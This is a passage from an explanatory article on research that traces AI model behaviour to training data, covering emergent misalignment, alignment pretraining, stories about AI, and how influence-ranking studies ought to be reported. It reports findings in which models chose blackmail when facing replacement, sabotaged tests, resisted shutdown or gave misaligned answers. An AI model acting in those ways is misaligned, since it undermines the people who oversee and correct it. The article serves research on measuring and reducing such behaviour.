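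The two tests also measure different things. Removal measures the combined effect of documents, so 20 near-copies of a useful exercise can all contribute. The relevance score measures whether a set represents everything the test case needs, so a second copy adds nothing. Neither test measures whether readers understand the model better after seeing the set. The studies also used different ranking methods, and Schoenegger and Roth did not test EK-FAC, so some of the disagreement may come from DataInf and LESS.

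### Training on each tenth of a ranking

Removing only the top-ranked documents doesn't test the effect of those in the middle. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole ranking in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Their datasets each held 6,000 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, of which they used 5,900 for training and 100 for evaluation. For most experiments they used the open model OLMo 3 7B.

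To measure misalignment, they asked each fine-tuned model 44 general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten answers to each. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated the answers from 0 to 9, and they counted ratings below 3 as misaligned. For the influence query, they weighted the gradients of the answers by their ratings, so that well-behaved and badly behaved answers had opposite signs and shared features, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. They trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, using four random initialisations and three data orders.

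The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

Paulo and colleagues then sorted the examples by score, cut the list into ten equal parts and trained models on each part alone. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points and the bottom tenth lowered it by 20. The rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step. The ranking was therefore informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones, which a test of only the top of the list could not have shown. The model was still misaligned 40 percent of the time without the most influential fifth of its data, so the top-ranked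 documents that a figure would show were not necessary for the behaviour.

The scores do not appear to simply pick out the most harmful advice. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies, rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent. The length of an example and the model's error on it also predicted little.

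Paulo and colleagues had good evidence that their influence ranking was right, but they could not say what made an example influential. One of the ten most influential career examples advises a customer service worker to explain a gap in employment by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Anyone who read only these two would conclude that brazen advice causes the misalignment. The researchers tested this kind of explanation by having a language model rate each example for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence score. A successful removal test therefore does not confirm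 what readers infer from the text of the examples.

In the same study, scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. At least in fine-tuning, then, rankings differ between models by more than chance in training can explain. Using another model's scores to choose which examples to remove usually worked less well than using the model's own.

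### Adding and removing text about AI

The passage about Hal suggested to Grosse and colleagues that a model that refuses to be shut down is imitating the AIs in its training text. If so, changing how much of that text a model is trained on should change how it behaves. Several groups tried this in 2026.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and text that portrays intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, negatively. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For two more models, they left the web text unfiltered and added about 1 percent of synthetic documents, in which AIs in high-stakes situations choose either the bad action or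 the good one.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of them, which came from articles and similar sources, and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for the article questions after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

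| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The filtered model is the closest anyone has come to the removal test for the Hal hypothesis, and the result goes in the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence than a proper removal test would give. The filter removed news, research and commentary along with fiction, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent can't be attributed to novels. No model was trained with a random 9.3 percent removed for comparison, and each condition had only one training run because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The filter also didn't use influence scores, so the experiment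 didn't test whether the top-ranked documents were the ones that mattered.

Training on misaligned documents raised the rate of misaligned answers only on questions that matched the documents, and after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a bad behaviour out of a model that knows the behaviour well. When they instead added the documents in the last 1 percent of training, the rate reached 74 percent before post-training. After post-training it was 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

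Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself. One set of 5,219 stories inserted kind AI characters into old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Another 28,872 stories followed a virtuous character that the model was later told to be. Both sets did much worse than the synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues think that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and they acknowledge that the synthetic documents resembled the test questions. Similarly, a LessWrong post, *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, reports that stories about benevolent angelic beings worked but seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that such beings are always good.

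In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in test scenarios where an AI faces replacement. They suspected that where safety training had gaps, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That supports the idea of a fallback but is weak evidence that science fiction was the source, since a model could also learn to resist replacement from stories about people who fear losing their jobs.

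The researchers then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail or the other test scenarios. About 14 million tokens of these stories lowered misalignment across the tests. In a larger experiment, training on stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed characters with good "mental health" to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

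This is good evidence that stories can change conduct in situations they don't describe. It is weaker evidence that earlier stories caused the problem. The model trained on 14 million tokens of stories was compared with one that skipped that training stage, not with one trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. Other material also worked. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma, with no fiction in them, did as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still unsure what makes stories effective, and that any stories of kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

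OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) separates the effect of the documents' content from the effect of training on documents about AI. It compares three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One was trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, one on the same amount of misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

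On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In tests of ordinary conversation, the model given aligned documents and the model given misaligned documents both behaved at least as well as the untouched copy, usually to a similar degree. The model given aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one given misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

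OpenAI researchers suggest that documents about misalignment, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. They call the results preliminary, and other documents, larger amounts or earlier training might work better. But if stories of misbehaving AIs simply taught a model to misbehave, the two sets of documents should have pushed it in opposite directions. They did so consistently only on questions close to the documents.

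## What a reader without the corpus can check

Few readers can retrain a model to test an explanation, and they cannot search a private corpus, so they have to rely on what the researchers published. Grosse et al., Ruis et al. and Chang et al. all ranked pretraining documents for models with billions of parameters, but they released very different material.

| Material | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
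|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Private | Private | Public (C4) |
| Queries and completions | 29, in full | 100 per model, in full | 5,415 facts, with the models' outputs |
| Top-ranked documents | Ten for the shutdown query, five for the paperclips query, fewer for others | Those in which the team found an answer or a slope procedure | The top passages for every query, in a web viewer |
| Random or lower-ranked documents | None | A chart summarising three random samples of 500, and a few lower-ranked documents that contain answers | Anyone can draw random passages from C4 |

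### Recomputing the claims

Grosse and colleagues write that, for the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 documents for the shutdown query share short strings of words with it. They print the first ten, so a reader can check part of the claim. Each of the first eight contains "existing" or "as long as", and both phrases occur in the assistant's reply. In one case the match comes from a spam comment on a blog. A reader has to trust the researchers about the other ten. A reader has to take even more on trust for the reply about Justin Bieber, because the researchers characterise the large model's top 50 documents for it but print only one.

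The lists for the shutdown query give the order of the documents but not their scores, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the passage about Hal scored above the next document. For seven other queries, the appendix gives the scores of six documents per model but mostly replaces their text with a crowdworker's summary. These tables include the ranks that the figures skip, but a reader couldn't detect a document left out of both, because two listed scores such as 0.055 and 0.046 don't show whether another document fell between them.

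Ruis and colleagues released the documents in which they found answers, so a reader can confirm that these documents answer 22 of the smaller model's 40 factual questions. Confirming that the top 500 documents for each of the other 18 held no answer would require the full lists. The missing documents matter most for the study's central finding, that answers to reasoning questions almost never rank high, because that finding consists almost entirely of cases where the researchers found no answer. To check it, a reader would need 20,000 pairs of queries and documents for each model.

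Their correlation results are easier to check. They released the correlation between the document scores for every pair of their 100 queries, 4,950 pairs per model. A reader can recompute the averages, recount the slope pairs above the highest outside correlation, or try a different analysis, such as leaving out pairs whose completions differ only in their numbers. A reader has to trust the correlations themselves, since computing them takes the scores of all 5 million documents.

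Cohere did not release the code behind those scores because it is part of the company's internal infrastructure. To compensate, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and scored its 4,656 training documents with both their own code and a public implementation of EK-FAC. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993 and shared an average of 46.7 of their top 50 documents. The further approximations needed for the large models, tested on the same small model, lowered the correlation with the full method to 0.95 with the settings for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.93 with those for the 35-billion-parameter model. These results are good evidence that the code does what the researchers say, but they cannot show how complete the researchers' account of the resulting rankings is.

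With more effort, a reader could use the later version of the larger model, which Cohere has published, to score the released slope documents against passages from an open corpus and see whether the slope documents stand out. The result would be rough, because the later version had more training than the model in the study and the public EK-FAC code only handles models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

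Readers have to take much less on trust from Chang and colleagues. Anyone can count the passages in C4 that mention a fact, run a word search for comparison or draw a random sample. The researchers write that the top passages are entirely irrelevant "in a relatively small number of cases", and readers can count those cases in the web viewer.

Readers can use the released material to find faults in the study's answer key. Under this key, the 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong, but for 28.5 percent of these, the top passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of the supposed errors turned out to be correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key lists him as a comedian. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the key places it in Australia, and both countries have one.

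The same figures show how far the set of queries differs from facts in general. The model was right on 71 percent of the 5,415 facts but on only 32.4 percent of the full collection they came from. Chang and colleagues explain that they drew the facts at random but limited the number that all their models got wrong. Their percentages therefore describe facts that models tend to know. Recomputing the influence scores is the only step most readers can't do, because it takes too much storage and computation.

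Several 2026 studies also use models with public training data, such as the OLMo series. Dagli and colleagues report that advice on a US government shutdown was the most influential training text for a prompt about shutting down an AI, and a reader can search the corpus for similar pages and count them. No one outside Anthropic can do this for the passage about Hal.

### Why documents that fit a finding cannot test it

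Every slope document that Ruis and colleagues released shows how to calculate a slope, because that was the condition for including it. If slope documents were no more common in the top 100 than elsewhere in the scan, the researchers would still have found some, and the released set would look the same. The set therefore provides no evidence that slope documents are more common in the top 100, however many documents it contains.

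The same applies to the forum post at rank 2,140. The researchers printed it because it contains a reasoning step, so a reader can't infer from it what else ranks nearby.

Such documents are still useful for judging the criterion. For instance, the worksheet that counts as containing the step 5 − 3 = 2 simplifies 2(5 − 3) to 2(2) in the middle of a longer calculation, but the step itself is never written out. The researchers note that finding the answer there requires knowing the rules of arithmetic notation. Without the text, a reader couldn't judge whether counting this worksheet is fair or too generous.

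A fair test needs documents that researchers selected without regard to the finding. Ruis and colleagues came close when they searched a random part of the scan for reasoning steps. They chose 43 documents for their content before looking up their ranks, so the ranks could have contradicted the finding. But the supplement includes only one example of each step, even when they found several, so a reader cannot reproduce the count of 43.

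### What a small random sample would add

A random sample from the scan would show how common a theme is among documents that nobody chose. Suppose that a fraction p of the scan is about an artificial mind that wants to survive. The chance that n random documents include none on this theme is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a sample with no such documents leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

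$$
p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

If none of 100 random documents from the corpus is on the theme, the theme's rate in the corpus is below about 3 percent. If one of the 100 is, the limit rises to about 4.7 percent. If none of 1,000 is, the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

Reading even the smaller sample, 100 sequences of 512 tokens, takes a few hours and would be enough to rule out plain chance as the explanation for the shutdown list. Three of the ten documents printed for the largest model fit the shutdown theme well. If 3 percent of the scan were on the theme, a random list of ten would include three or more such documents only about once in 380 tries.

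Measuring how strongly the list favours the theme requires the larger sample. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the theme could make up as much as 3 percent of the corpus, the top of the ranking might favour it only about twofold, whereas a limit of 0.3 percent would mean the top favours it at least twentyfold.

A random sample cannot show that a theme is rare in absolute terms, however. In a scan of 10 million sequences, a rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 30,000 sequences. A random sample also cannot separate the influence of a theme from the influence of shared vocabulary, because that requires a lexical baseline.

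A harder question is how much of the influence comes from a theme. To answer it, the researchers would divide the ranking into fixed bands, publish each band's share of the summed positive influence, and draw 100 documents at random from each band. The numbers below are invented.

| Ranks | Share of positive influence | On-theme documents among 100 | Theme's share of all positive influence |
|---|---|---|---|
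| 1 to 1,000 | 10% | 30 | 3.0% |
| 1,001 to 100,000 | 30% | 5 | 1.5% |
| Below 100,000 | 60% | 0 | 0 to 1.8% |

In this example, the theme would account for between about 4.5 and 6.3 percent of the influence, even though it makes up 30 percent of the top band. Sampling error in the upper two bands would widen this range, and the method assumes that on-theme documents score about as high as others in their band. Reading 300 documents would be enough to refute a claim that a behaviour comes "primarily" from one kind of text, although the top ten alone would have seemed to support it.

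### A minimum report

With these materials, a reader could check most claims about a list of top documents:

1. **The queries, fixed before anyone reads the documents, and the number run.** Readers need both to rule out cherry-picking among queries.
2. **An unbroken list of the top k documents, with ranks, scores and any filter decisions.** The scores show whether the first document stands apart from the tenth, and the filter decisions show which documents the researchers considered spurious. If the researchers crop a passage, they should also provide the full sequence.
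3. **Documents drawn at random from the scan and from set ranges of ranks.** They show how common a theme is and how quickly resemblance to the query fades.
4. **The same list for control queries.** Documents that top both lists reflect something the queries share, such as their format. It also helps to state how often each printed document appears for other queries. Ruis and colleagues do this for a few: a page of trivia that answers the question about the tallest mountain is in the top ten for 4 of 40 factual queries, while a page about houseflies is in the top ten only for the query about their larvae.
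5. **The share of influence that the printed documents hold.** Without it, a reader may take the strongest contributors for the main ones. The researchers should also say whether the total includes negative scores.
6. **Counts with their denominators.** Words such as "a majority" and "numerous", which Grosse and colleagues use, give a reader no rate to compare with anything.

Most of this takes little extra work, because the researchers already have a score for every document in the scan. The control queries take more. Ruis and colleagues repeated the whole experiment for them.

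None of the three studies supplies all of these items. Chang and colleagues come closest, because readers can draw the random documents themselves. Ruis and colleagues ran control queries and give several counts with denominators, but they don't give an unbroken list. Grosse and colleagues print unbroken lists for two queries, but they provide no control queries or random documents.

### What a developer can release from a private corpus

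Developers have reasons to keep a corpus private that are unrelated to the quality of the research. Much of the text belongs to other people, and distributing whole books or articles is legally far riskier than quoting from them. Web text also contains personal data about people who never agreed to appear in a research paper. The mix of sources is a commercial secret because it would help competitors train similar models. Ruis and colleagues describe their models and pretraining data as proprietary.

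Queries, filter rules, counts, shares of influence and influence scores contain no training text, so copyright and personal data are no obstacle to releasing them. A developer could identify each document by an arbitrary number and publish its score for every query. For a study with 100 queries and 5 million documents, that would be 500 million scores, or about 2 gigabytes. Readers could then recompute every correlation, measure how concentrated the influence is and check whether the same documents rank highest for unrelated queries. They could not check any claim about what the documents contain.

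Summaries can partly make up for not having the documents. A one-sentence description of each document, like those crowdworkers wrote for Grosse and colleagues, avoids most copyright problems and can leave out names. Readers would still depend on whoever wrote the descriptions, but less so if the top-influence documents were mixed with random ones and the writers didn't know which were which.

Releasing the text of random documents is harder to reconcile with keeping the corpus secret. If a developer labelled 1,000 of them by source, outsiders could estimate each source's share of the corpus to within about 3 percentage points, or about 10 points with 100 documents. Ruis and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of sources by publishing how over-represented each source is near the top of the influence ranking, rather than its share of the training data. The same approach would work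 for themes, but it would hide how common each theme is.

Copyright and personal data are weaker objections to a sample of 100, because a person can read that many documents and remove names by hand. Both developers have already published private training text. Grosse and colleagues print several hundred words of an Arthur C. Clarke novel that is still in copyright, and Ruis and colleagues print a news item that names a 19-year-old climber. Those researchers could choose which documents to show, which a random sample would not allow, so a developer might want the right to withhold some documents. The upper limit would still hold if the developer reported how many it withheld and counted each one as on-theme.

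An outside auditor could check claims that depend on the full text by signing a confidentiality agreement, drawing the sample and publishing only the counts. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete ranked list before anyone reads the documents. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the list changes, so the auditor could later confirm that the printed documents match the original ranking, with none skipped.
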